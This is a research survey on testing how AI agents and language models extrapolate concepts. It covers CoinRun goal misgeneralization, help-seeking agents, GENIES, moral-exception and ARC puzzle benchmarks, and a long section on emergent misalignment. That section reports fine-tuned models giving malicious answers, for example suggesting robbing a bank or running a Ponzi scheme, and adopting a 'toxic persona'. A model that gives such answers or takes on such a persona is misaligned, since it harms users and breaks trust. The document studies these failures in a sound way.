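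That best method calculated the highest possible reward for each level exactly, which a developer would not normally be able to do. A more realistic version used the highest reward the agent had ever earned in the level. This worked badly in a game adapted from one by Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent collects keys and earns a reward only for opening chests. Training levels usually had many chests and few keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In levels with many keys and few chests, the agent rarely earned a high reward by luck, so the program underestimated the agent's regret, and one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training.

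The adversary must also be able to find the revealing levels. In the main experiments, it could not turn an ordinary level into a revealing one. In a further test it could, and the agent could learn the right goal even when the original training set contained no revealing levels.

This approach solves a different problem from the one ACE addresses. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in the revealing levels. In CoinRun, that means someone has already programmed the game to reward the coin wherever it is. If the developer has not decided what should count as success in an unusual situation, the adversary can find the situation but cannot determine what the agent should do there. The adversary may be most useful in concept extrapolation for picking out situations for people to judge.

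### Agents that ask for help

An agent could instead hand over control when it reaches an unfamiliar situation. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in CoinRun. They trained one agent on levels with the coin at the right end and an expert agent on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played levels with randomly placed coins and could ask the expert which move to make next.

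In the simplest methods, the agent asked for help when it was unsure which action to take. This improved its results even when it asked very rarely. But it usually asked after reaching the right-hand wall, long after passing the coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest that it may have noticed that the coin was missing. Or it may simply have been unsure because the training levels ended as soon as the character reached that spot, so it had no experience of staying there.

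Asking the expert for help at random times did better than these methods, and about as well as a more elaborate method that looked for unusual patterns in the agent's internal signals. Random requests have the advantage that some come early in the level, when the expert can still lead the agent to the coin. Any test of asking for help should therefore include an agent that asks just as often but at random.

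To see how much better an agent could do, the researchers trained two controllers directly on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. One received the game's images and gave the expert control 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The other received only the first agent's internal signals. It gave the expert control 6.1 percent of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4 percent when it was not, mostly near ledges. Both controllers did far better than any other method, but the second had apparently learned that help is useful near ledges, where many of the coins were.

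Trinh and colleagues concluded that the first agent's internal signals did not represent the coin. This fits the finding that the critic's estimates did not depend on the coin. However, they examined only one late layer of the network, and earlier layers may have contained the information. Their conclusion may also explain why ACE could find the coin, since ACE learned its candidate rewards from the images, while a method that relies on the agent's own signals cannot be used to ask about a feature missing from those signals.

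In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues more broadly that some new situations are ambiguous however well an agent has trained. For example, a coffee-making robot that has only ever worked on clear surfaces cannot learn from its training whether breaking a vase is bad. Constant human supervision would be impractical, so he wants agents to recognize such situations and ask.

Plaut also reports newer CoinRun experiments in which the mentor takes over for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. The two best methods were simple. In one, the agent asked when its most likely action had a low probability, and in the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step. Several more sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Plaut notes that the fixed-probability method works only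 because going to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. The longer the agent wanders without finding the coin, the more likely it is to have asked. He suggests changing the game so that reaching the wrong goal kills the agent, which would make asking late useless.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) introduces a larger benchmark, YRC-Bench, that covers grid worlds, video games and simulated robot tasks. The agent cannot practice with the expert during training, so it has no experience of asking for help when the test begins. For each step that the expert controls, the score falls by α times the expert's average reward per step. If the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, that average is 0.2, so 10 steps of help lower the score by 2 points when α is 1 and by 1 point when α is 0.5. The benchmark repeats the test for several values of α and measures the area under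 the resulting curve, so a method cannot win merely because the designer chose a value of α that favors it.

Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods in 19 environments. No method was consistently the best, and all performed substantially worse than a controller trained with access to the expert and the test environment. These scores measure whether asking for help was worthwhile, but they do not separate questions about what the goal is from questions about how to reach it. An agent that asks for help with difficult jumps could score well without recognizing that its goal is ambiguous. In CoinRun, the tester should also report how often the agent asks for help when the coin first comes into view.

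### Comparing behavior with internal signals

When an agent takes a wrong turn, its path alone may not show whether it was heading for something else or was mistaken about the goal's location. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate these explanations. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, text maps of grid worlds and asked it to move one step at a time to a marked square. The model got its goal from written instructions, unlike the CoinRun agents, which learned theirs from reward.

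The model chose the optimal move less often as the grids became larger and had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that its errors came from the difficulty of the task and not from a preference for a particular direction, such as right. When it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time.

The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one of them contained a useless key. The model collected the key in 67.3 percent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 percent of runs, compared with 75.5 percent in the same grid without a key, but with only about 100 runs of each kind, that difference could easily be due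 to chance. The evidence that the model tends to go for the key is stronger, and this tendency resembles that of the agents that collected too many keys in the chest game. Here it may come from text about games in which keys are useful, since the researchers had not rewarded the model for collecting them.

Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal signals. The reconstructed maps were coarse but showed roughly where the model placed itself and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with them. The signals contained more information about the layout and later steps before the model reasoned about its next move, and more about the immediate move afterward.

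With such a map, a tester can check whether a wrong move would have been right if the map were correct. If so, the model was probably mistaken about the grid but still heading for the intended goal. If the map is accurate and the model still turns toward the key, it more likely has the wrong goal. A tester can't distinguish these cases from behavior alone. The model may not use the information a probe finds, so a stronger test would be to alter the signals that represent the goal's position and check whether the model changes direction.

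Another option is to build agents whose rules people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) proposes agents based on decision trees, which choose each action through a series of yes-or-no tests. It applies them to a grid world where the goal is always in the top right corner during training. If none of the tree's tests involve the goal's position, a reader can see the problem before anyone moves the goal. This is practical only if the tree is small enough to read.

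### Did the agent ever have the right concept?

The online post *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* argues that the term "misgeneralization" can suggest that an agent learned the intended concept and then extended it badly, when the agent may never have learned that concept. The post contrasts two AI systems that both appear to make people happy during training. The first pursues a concept of happiness that differs from ours in extreme cases, and ends up keeping people in cells on opiates. The second has several unrelated goals that happened to produce the same behavior in training. The post compares the second system to human evolution. Our ancestors were never pursuing a concept of genetic fitness, so people who use contraception are not misapplying one.

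Several replies defended the term as a description of behavior. On this reading, an agent misgeneralizes if it acts well in training and then acts in a way its programmers did not intend, whatever is going on inside it. Shah and colleagues' definition is of this kind and explicitly does not require the agent to have an internal representation of a goal. A researcher on the 2022 CoinRun study replied that the first system should not count, because it would still be doing well on the objective its designers had set. The researcher also admitted that the study's definition was flawed, partly because it is unclear what a reward function means outside the environment it was written for.

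The behavioral definition is enough for scoring a test, since an agent that runs past the coin fails whether or not it represents the coin. The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy. A small amount of feedback might be enough to redirect an agent that represents the coin but does not pursue it, whereas an agent that does not represent the coin first has to learn what a coin is.

A tester could check whether a CoinRun agent has learned the concept of a coin by training one agent on ordinary levels and another on the same levels with the coin invisible. Both would earn a reward at the right end of the level, but only the first could learn about coins. The tester would then reward both for reaching visible coins in random places. If the first agent learned this new task much faster, it had probably acquired something useful about coins. If both learned at the same speed, the tester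 would have little reason to say that the first had ever had the concept. Probing both networks for the coin's position would provide a second check.

It is harder to tell whether an agent pursues one wrong goal or a mixture of several. To test whether their agents chose consistently, Brown and Young gave each object a score and used the scores to predict the agents' choices in pairs they had held back. The predictions were right about 90 percent of the time, so the agents were not choosing erratically. But an agent with separate attractions to red things and to crosses would also rank objects consistently, with red crosses at the top. To separate the two explanations, a tester would have to change the conditions, such as by making red objects harder to see, and check whether the attraction to crosses stays the same.

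## Testing language models

A CoinRun agent may run past the coin because it never learned what a coin is. A language model rarely fails for this reason, because it has learned to predict text from a large part of the internet, which covers coins, smiles, fairness and nearly everything else that people have words for. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples. As Clymer, Baker and colleagues argued in *Generalization Analogies* (2023), fine-tuning mostly draws out concepts that the model already has. A test therefore has to show which concept the fine-tuning examples drew out.

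Testers can study how a language model extrapolates concepts in two ways. They can fine-tune the model on narrow examples that fit several rules and then question it about something else, or they can leave it unchanged and describe a new case in the prompt. Either test loses its value if the model's training data already contained the answers.

### Reward models and the $100 offer

Clymer and colleagues built a testbed, GENIES, to prepare for a time when people can no longer judge an AI system's work. Developers could then train a system only on answers that people can check, and hope that it applies the same standard to the rest. Nobody can directly measure whether it does, so GENIES uses similar shifts from one task to another where people can check both. It contains 69 pairs of datasets. For each pair, the researchers trained a reward model on one dataset and tested it on the other. A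 reward model chooses the better of two responses to an instruction, so guessing would be right half the time.

Most of the experiments used LLaMA-30B, a language model from 2023. After training on Python programming problems, it chose the right response to 84 percent of questions about US history. It appeared to have learned to prefer the response that follows the instruction, since Python programming and US history have little else in common.

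A test that is far from the training data does not necessarily show which concept a model has learned. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an online post, uses forks to illustrate how tests can differ from training data. A network trained on forks with three and five tines has to fill a gap when it sees four tines. Six tines take it outside its training range in one respect, and a wooden fork with two tines, seen from below, does so in several. None of these forks would reveal that the network had learned the wrong rule if that rule also classified them correctly. History questions have the same limitation as tests of language models, because a response that follows the instruction also tends to sound like ordinary, competent internet text, so it does not show which of the two the model has learned to produce.

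Clymer and colleagues therefore wrote conflict cases. In one set, the instruction forbade something, such as answering in capital letters, but mentioned that anyone who did it would receive $100. Models trained on ordinary instructions and exam questions often preferred the disobedient response. They also preferred accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones. In another pair of datasets, the better response was always the shorter one in training and the longer one in the test, so length played the role that the printed word plays in HappyFaces.

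The researchers then compared the models' choices with a simple rule that picks the response more predictable to the original language model. LLaMA-30B agreed with this rule on 70 percent of the test examples and with the correct answers on 66 percent. There is only weak evidence that it learned the rule from the training examples, where the more predictable response was usually the better one. How well the rule worked on a training dataset correlated only weakly (0.2) with how closely the model followed it afterward. Clymer and colleagues suspect instead that fine-tuning more easily brings out features common in internet text, such as an agreeable manner, but they consider their evidence for this weak too.

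A low score can also mean that the model lacks the skill. To allow for this, Clymer and colleagues divide the model's accuracy, *S*, by the best accuracy, *T*, that they could get by training on examples of the test task itself. They call the result elicitation. A stricter version first subtracts the accuracy, *Z*, of the "less surprising" rule:

elicitation = *S* / *T* and differential elicitation = (*S* − *Z*) / *T*.

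If *S* is 60 percent, *T* is 90 percent and *Z* is 45 percent, elicitation is 67 percent and differential elicitation is 17 percent. The elicitation figure is inflated, since guessing alone would give 50 / 90, or 56 percent. The formula treats every correct answer as a sign of ability, although a guess between two responses is correct half the time.

On the 15 hardest pairs, a perfect method would have averaged about 48 percent on the stricter measure. Standard fine-tuning averaged 4 percent, and the best method, mass mean shift, averaged 12 percent. Mass mean shift leaves the model's parameters unchanged and searches for a direction in the model's internal signals that separates good responses from bad ones. It was less accurate than standard fine-tuning when the training and test examples came from the same dataset (86 percent versus 94 percent), and it was close to chance or worse on 6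 of the 15 pairs. Larger LLaMA models did better on distant subjects but, on average, no better on the pairs designed to reveal a wrong rule.

GENIES cannot be used to compare DivDis with ACE, because its rules allow a method to see only one test example at a time, which removes the unlabeled conflict cases both methods need. Clymer and colleagues set this rule to prevent methods from clustering the test examples, which would be unrealistically easy when every pair contains one clearly good response and one clearly bad one. GENIES therefore measures how a model generalizes from narrow labels when it has no other evidence that two concepts can conflict.

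### From insecure code to robbing a bank

Fine-tuning can also lead a model to extrapolate a concept that nobody intended. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

The rules "write insecure code", "give answers that harm the user" and "answer as a villain would" all fit the 6,000 examples and produce the same code. Broad questions serve as conflict cases because the rules lead to different answers. For example, when the model is asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the rule about insecure code gives it no reason to change its usual answer.

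In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated the experiment with better controls. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned separate copies of the model on each kind of answer, then asked the copies 44 broad questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent toward people or promoted something illegal or unethical, but not if it only expressed a wish for more power.

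The copies trained on wrong answers became misaligned whichever subject the answers covered. When asked for quick ways to make money, one trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned, so neither the subjects nor fine-tuning itself can explain the effect. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

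The fine-tuning also did more than strip away the model's safety training. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became misaligned to a similar degree. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment (2026)* notes another difference from a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. An emergently misaligned model can still refuse a direct harmful request while giving sinister answers to open questions.

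Wrong answers to math problems had about the same effect as bad medical advice, even though a wrong math answer rarely hurts anyone. This suggests that the concept is something like "be the sort of speaker who gives people bad answers" rather than "recommend dangerous things". A tester could also check whether the bad answers reflect incompetence or malice. If too much of a medicine was dangerous but too little was not, a malicious speaker would tend to recommend too much, while a merely incompetent one would sometimes recommend too much and sometimes too little.

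Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, by rewarding wrong answers. It too became misaligned in several subjects. A reward is a single number with far less information than a written answer, so the researchers inferred that the broad concept was already in the model and easy to elicit. In its reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as a different character, such as a "bad boy".

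### How to measure a change of character

Rates of emergent misalignment from different studies are hard to compare because researchers discard different answers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment (2026)* asks 56 open questions and uses two GPT-4o judges, one for alignment with human values and one for coherence. It drops incoherent answers and stray code, and counts refusals as fully aligned.

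Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 20 are incoherent, 10 are code, 10 are refusals and 14 are misaligned. These rules exclude the incoherent answers and the code, so the rate is 14 out of 70, or 20 percent. Counting every answer would give 14 percent, and excluding refusals along with the incoherent answers and code would give 14 out of 60, or about 23 percent. Wang and colleagues used a stricter judge and replaced incoherent answers with new ones instead of dropping them. Testers should publish all the counts so that readers can recalculate the rate.

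The other data in the training set matter even more. *Activation Oracles (2025)* describes six models, based on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. Half of each training set was ordinary chat. Only the Qwen model trained on financial advice became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18 percent, plus or minus 8 points. *Activation Oracles* attributes the low rates to the chat data.

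This explanation makes sense in terms of candidate concepts, because "always answer as a villain would" fits a dataset of nothing but bad financial advice but not one that also contains thousands of helpful conversations. "Give bad financial advice" fits both datasets. Like the labeled landbirds on water in Waterbirds, the helpful conversations are useful to a developer but remove the ambiguity that a tester wants to study. Harmless examples can also help when added afterward. Wang and colleagues found that 200 of them were enough to remove the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

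### Was it a persona?

Wang and colleagues argue that language models learn to imitate many characters, or personas, from the text they read, and that fine-tuning on bad answers activates an unpleasant one. To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal signals into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning. They then added each one to the signals of the original GPT-4o to see which produced misaligned answers.

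The researchers named one of the ten features with the strongest effect "toxic persona". Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. This is not surprising, because they had selected the features for their effect on misaligned answers. The same features also worked in several models trained on different subjects, which is more informative. The toxic persona feature sometimes became more active before the 44 questions had revealed any problem, so it could serve as an early warning.

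*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) reports similar features in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning strengthened features linked to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those linked to the model's identity as an assistant. Adding single features to aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. The researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The search shows what the features respond to, but establishing that the stories created them would require training a model without such stories.

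A plainer explanation is that fine-tuning pushes the model's signals in roughly the same direction whatever the question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found moderate to high overlap between the shifts that fine-tuning caused on training prompts and on the broad test questions. They could also use the model's signals from before fine-tuning to partly predict how misaligned its answer to each question would be, which suggests that its earlier tendencies matter. They varied the training schedule but found no run that stayed better aligned while learning the narrow task as well.

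The two accounts are compatible, since the common direction could be the persona. But Zhang and colleagues describe the misalignment as uneven across questions, which counts slightly against the idea that the model has taken on one consistent character. A tester could check by asking the model many questions that a villain, a prankster and an incompetent person would answer differently, then seeing whether one character accounts for most of the answers. Scimeca and colleagues ran the same kind of test on classifiers, using colored shapes instead of personalities.

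The spread of a persona follows a pattern. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable? (2026)* compares how often five fine-tuned models showed a persona inside and outside the training subject. The two rates lie close to a straight line after a probit transformation, which converts each percentage to a position on a bell curve. Suppose, hypothetically, that the rate outside the subject is always one standard deviation lower. A model that shows the persona in 50 percent of answers within the subject would show it in 16 percent of answers elsewhere, and a model at 84 percent within the subject would show it in 50 percent elsewhere.

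Such a line lets a tester estimate the spread for a model without measuring it. For models left out of the calculation, the predictions explained a median of 94 percent of the variation for a sycophantic persona and 67 percent for an unsafe one. Two standard ways of keeping the changes to a model small made little difference to the spread. The persona spread widely when developers trained the early layers and generally less when they trained later ones.

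### Removing a concept while the model trains

If fine-tuning calls up an unwanted concept, a developer might block that concept during training. Concept ablation fine-tuning, a method from 2025, does this by removing the concept's direction from the model's internal signals. If *h* is the list of numbers that represents the signals at some point in the network, and *v* is a direction of length 1 that represents the concept, the method replaces *h* with

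*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*) *v*.

The new signals contain nothing along *v*, so training has to fit the examples in some other way. In HappyFaces, this would mean erasing whatever represents the printed word, which would force the classifier to use the expression. The method requires no new labels, but the developer has to know which concept to erase and where to find it.

Experiments on an already misaligned model suggest that a single direction can account for most of its misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace (2026)* reviews one in which researchers calculated this direction as the average difference between two sets of signals at layer 24. Removing the direction at every layer reduced the model's misalignment from 17 percent to 0.25 percent. Removing it at layer 24 alone reduced misalignment to 4 percent.

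A developer could identify the right concept and still change very little by removing its direction in the wrong place. When the researchers removed the same direction from the changes that fine-tuning had made to the model's parameters, misalignment fell only from 17 to 13 percent. The direction they measured in the signals was almost at right angles to the direction in which the fine-tuning pushed, with a cosine of 0.04. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* likewise found that removing a small group of directions from the signals eliminated the misalignment, but removing them from the corrections made during training did not.

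These experiments also began with a model that had visibly failed, which made the direction easy to find. A developer who has not yet seen the failure would have to guess which concepts to block. A fair test of concept ablation would hide the unwanted concept from the developer, as a fair version of HappyFaces would hide the features. It would also include concepts that should stay, to check that the method does not erase them.

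### When people allow an exception

Prompts can test finer distinctions than fine-tuning, because a tester can change one detail of a case and ask again. Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) did this with moral rules in *When to Make Exceptions*. Their test, MoralExceptQA, contains 148 short stories about someone who might break a rule, each with the question of whether that would be all right. People in the United States had already judged the stories, and the majority's view counts as the correct answer.

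Sixty-six stories are about cutting in line. Only 5 percent of people would let someone skip an airport line because their flight leaves in three hours, but 88 percent would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar order first. In another 54 stories, a stranger offers a man money to damage his neighbor's property, and the sum and the damage vary. The last 28 use a rule that the researchers invented. A summer camp forbids children to jump into the pool with a big splash, in some stories because the water would ruin the art beside it and in others because the noise would distract the children making the art. Because the camp is invented, a model's training data cannot include opinions about it, though it may include many about lines and property.

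The camp stories are the closest to concept extrapolation because the right answer depends on the rule's purpose. If the rule protects the art from water, a child who makes a big but silent splash still defeats that purpose, and only 32 percent of people would let her jump. If the rule protects the art class from noise and there is no class that day, the reason for the rule no longer applies.

Jin and colleagues tested models from 2022 and earlier, including InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. They also tested MoralCoT, a method that has InstructGPT answer questions about the rule's purpose and about who would gain or lose before giving a verdict. The table includes a program that always answers no. The F1 score, out of 100, balances missed exceptions against false ones, which plain accuracy does not.

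| | Accuracy, all stories | F1, all stories | F1, lines | F1, property | F1, pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 48.8 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 57.6 | 48.4 |
| Always "no" | 60.8 | 46.0 | 33.3 | 70.6 | 33.3 |
| InstructGPT | 64.4 | 53.9 | 42.4 | 70.0 | 50.5 |
| MoralCoT | 66.1 | 64.5 | 62.1 | 70.7 | 54.0 |

InstructGPT almost never allowed an exception to the rule, and nearly 99 percent of its mistakes came from rejecting one. MoralCoT allowed exceptions more often, but it got only two or three more of the 148 stories right. Its improvement came almost entirely from the stories about lines. On the invented rule, it scored less than six points above random answers, and with only 28 stories that difference could easily be due to chance.

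MoralCoT also did worse than InstructGPT on cross-entropy against the human answers, scoring 3.20 to InstructGPT's 1.59 (lower is better). Its answers matched the majority's slightly more often, but it was much more confident in the answers that people disagreed with.

Of the intermediate questions, InstructGPT did worst on those about the purpose of the rule, where it was right 40 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for guessing. In 79 percent of its explanations, it quoted the rule without mentioning what was unusual about the story. The prompts had told it which considerations were relevant, so a better score would not have shown that a model can identify them unprompted. A stricter test would ask the model to identify which details of the story matter before asking it about purpose or harm.

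These results come from models several generations old, and current models may well do better. The test design is still useful because new rules are easy to invent. A tester could write a new camp rule for each model, survey people about it after the model's training cutoff, and use pairs of stories that differ only in whether the rule's purpose applies.

### Checking the rule as well as the answer

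Puzzles made from colored grids largely avoid the disagreement about answers that moral stories allow. Each puzzle in François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) pointed out that solving one puzzle that involves counting does not show that a solver can count. They chose 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different", and wrote ten puzzles for each, with three test grids per puzzle. In one puzzle about sameness, only objects of the same shape remain, while in another, only lines with the same orientation remain.

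People solved about 91 percent of the grids, averaged over the 16 concepts, with three guesses at each grid. The winning program from a 2020 ARC competition solved 51 percent, and GPT-4, which received the grids as text, solved 19 percent. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found that GPT-4V, a version that accepts images, did substantially worse.

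Two years later, the best models matched people on the text version. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers gave each model one attempt to produce the finished grid and state the rule. They then sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended concept, those that fit the examples in an unintended way, and those that did not fit the examples. The models in the table received the grids as text and could run code, while people saw images.

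| | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule sorted the objects by size, broke ties by the number that stands for each color, and removed the first two. This fit every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the color in the middle of the grid. Claude used a rule about which color numbers occurred least often and still got the right answer. Unlike Gemini's test grid, Claude's was not a conflict case, so only the written rule showed that Claude had missed the intended concept.

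The comparison with people is less certain than it appears in the table. Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19 percent of the human rules behind correct grids. If all of these rules were unintended, the human figure would be 26 percent, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be much smaller than 20 points. People also never saw the color codes, which the researchers meant to be arbitrary labels. People given grids of numbers might look for patterns in the numbers too, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this.

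When o3 worked from images and used code, it stated the intended rule 40.0 percent of the time but produced the correct grid only 29.2 percent of the time. It often understood the concept and then made a mistake in applying it. Judging by the grids alone would have overestimated o3's grasp of the concepts in text and underestimated it in images.

A model's stated rule does not prove how it reached its answer. Beger and colleagues found that more than 90 percent of the grids they checked matched the model's stated rule, but a rule that the model made up afterward and then followed would also match. The rules also varied between runs. When the researchers ran 48 test cases three times, a model's rule fell into the same class every time in only about 55 percent of the cases, so a single explanation does not reliably predict which concept a model will use next time.

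Testing a model on more grids per puzzle can show that it has inferred a wrong rule, without anyone having to read the rule. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles, and published 100 for each of the 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids. They tested eight models with public parameters. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63 percent of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93 percent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 percent.

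Mondorf and colleagues take this as a sign that the models do not apply rules consistently, but two different failures could produce the same figures. A model may have the wrong rule and fail on every grid where that rule and the right one give different answers. It may also have the right rule but slip on one grid in ten, in which case it would complete all ten only 35 percent of the time. A tester could distinguish these failures by listing a few plausible wrong rules and checking whether the mistakes fall on the grids where those rules give a different answer.

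The new puzzles also provide some evidence about whether the models had seen the old ones. The eight models averaged 54 percent on the original ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023, and 31 percent on the new set. The gap may come partly from memorization of the old puzzles and partly from the new ones being harder. For instance, counting puzzles now require colored stripes laid over the grid instead of separate bars.

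Three examples may be too few to determine some of the rules. Mondorf and colleagues checked by hand that people could infer each rule without ambiguity, but this check relies on human ideas about which rules are natural. A small network they trained from scratch on the puzzles solved 18 percent of the grids after three examples of each rule and 77 percent after 24. The network had no earlier training to favor the intended rule, so it needed the extra examples to rule out the others.

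Qwen3.5-27B's internal signals grouped the puzzles more by what happens to the objects, such as recoloring or moving them, than by the 16 concepts. Mondorf and colleagues measured how often the signals were closer for two puzzles that share an operation or concept than for two that do not. At the layer with the clearest pattern, this happened 73 percent of the time for operations and 65 percent for concepts, compared with 50 percent by chance. The model may therefore extend the operation "recolor these objects" more reliably than the concept "inside". Testing this would require changing the signals and observing the answers, which the researchers leave to future work.

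### A small, pale fellow

Grid puzzles contain all the relevant information. Armstrong argues that language models have more trouble when a description leaves out the most important fact. His 2026 example is based on an old story in which Plato defines a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes responds by holding up a plucked chicken.

Armstrong gave Claude Fable 5 a disguised version. A scientist defines humans by their upright posture and lack of natural clothing. One listener, A, grabs "one of his fellows", B, by the neck and says that B is not a real human because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener, C, says that B fits the definition and that it would be wrong to exclude him. Armstrong asked the model who was right.

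The model's answer supported C on the grounds that being small, pale or slow does not make anyone less human. It mentioned the resemblance to the story about Plato and added that A should have looked for a plucked bird instead of grabbing his neighbor, but it did not raise the possibility that B was the bird. Armstrong takes this as evidence that language models reason well about the concepts they are given but do not keep checking whether those concepts fit the situation.

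A commenter objected that the description left out what any onlooker would see. Diogenes's audience could see the chicken, but the model had only a few words that suggested a person. Armstrong agreed that "fellow" was misleading but said this was the point, since models will be given descriptions that mislead by accident or by design. He also accepted that a good enough program for describing scenes would solve this case, but he expects any such program to fail on some other case.

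The objection is strong because most readers of the prompt would probably picture a person too, and a model that treated every small, pale individual as a possible chicken would be wrong and insulting. One reply to one prompt is also not enough to tell whether the model has a general weakness. Armstrong did not report how people answer the same question.

A controlled version would give people and models the same text. It would use many stories, most of them unrelated to Plato, each in two forms that differ only in a few clues. B would be a person in one form and an animal in the other, with clues that most human readers notice. The tester could add the clues one at a time to find out how many a model needs compared with a person, and show both groups a picture to see how much of the difficulty comes from the wording. Each model should answer every version of each story several times. A request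 for more information should earn credit only when the clues conflict.

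## Whether results from simple tests hold for more capable systems

Sorting captioned faces has no practical use in itself, so HappyFaces is useful only if its results are informative about harder cases. On AXRP, Filan asked Armstrong whether work on the face dataset would reveal much about extending a concept like legal equality. Armstrong said it might, but that this was a practical question, and that if he already knew the answer, he would have a decent theory of how to extrapolate concepts.

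Whether a result holds also depends on the kind of result. A failure carries over if larger systems make the same mistake as small ones, and a method carries over if it still works on harder material. A ranking of methods carries over if the best method on one test is also the best on the next. An insight can still hold after the method that produced it stops working.

Armstrong claimed to have learned two things from the faces. The first was that unlabeled data helps show which features can occur without each other. The second, which he had not been sure of, was that gradient descent, the standard way to train a network through many small corrections, can produce the candidate rules.

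The insight about unlabeled data seems to apply to legal equality. If everyone who votes in a country is a man who owns land, then women who own land and men who rent are conflict cases. Until such people ask to vote, the examples do not show whether the right belongs to men, to landowners, or only to men who own land. But the next step in HappyFaces, asking a person for the missing label, works badly here because the people with the authority to answer would be landowning men, and many of them would deny the vote to both groups.

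### Do different tests favor the same methods?

A method that resists spurious correlations well on one dataset can do poorly on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 methods. The methods' rankings on Waterbirds were only mildly similar to their rankings on CelebA, and tended to be the reverse of their rankings on NICO++, a set of photographs of common objects in varied settings. The best method on Waterbirds, a form of last-layer retraining, was the second worst on NICO++.

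To find out why, Bell and colleagues measured how much of each task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They trained one network in the ordinary way and another with more weight on examples from rare groups. Their measure compares how well the two networks explain the labels in the worst group:

*K* = log [P(labels | pictures, reweighted network) / P(labels | pictures, ordinary network)].

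A high *K* means that the misleading feature causes much of the difficulty. *K* was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++. A method that stops a network from relying on a misleading background has little to correct in NICO++, where the difficulty has other causes.

Bell and colleagues also built Citybirds, a dataset much like Waterbirds but with urban and rural scenes behind the birds. Both datasets had a *K* of 1.32, but the best method differed. On Waterbirds, a method that blends pairs of training pictures beat simple reweighting by 0.3 points. On Citybirds, reweighting was better by 2 points. The finding that both methods work well therefore held on both datasets, although their ranking changed.

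For a new dataset, Bell and colleagues recommend finding the established test with the nearest *K* and using the method that did best on it. This rule gave or tied for the best result on five of the eight datasets they tried. But most of the gains were small, and on one dataset the rule did almost 8 points worse than ReSample, which shows the network examples from rare groups more often. Using ReSample every time would have been about half a point better than the rule, averaged over the eight datasets.

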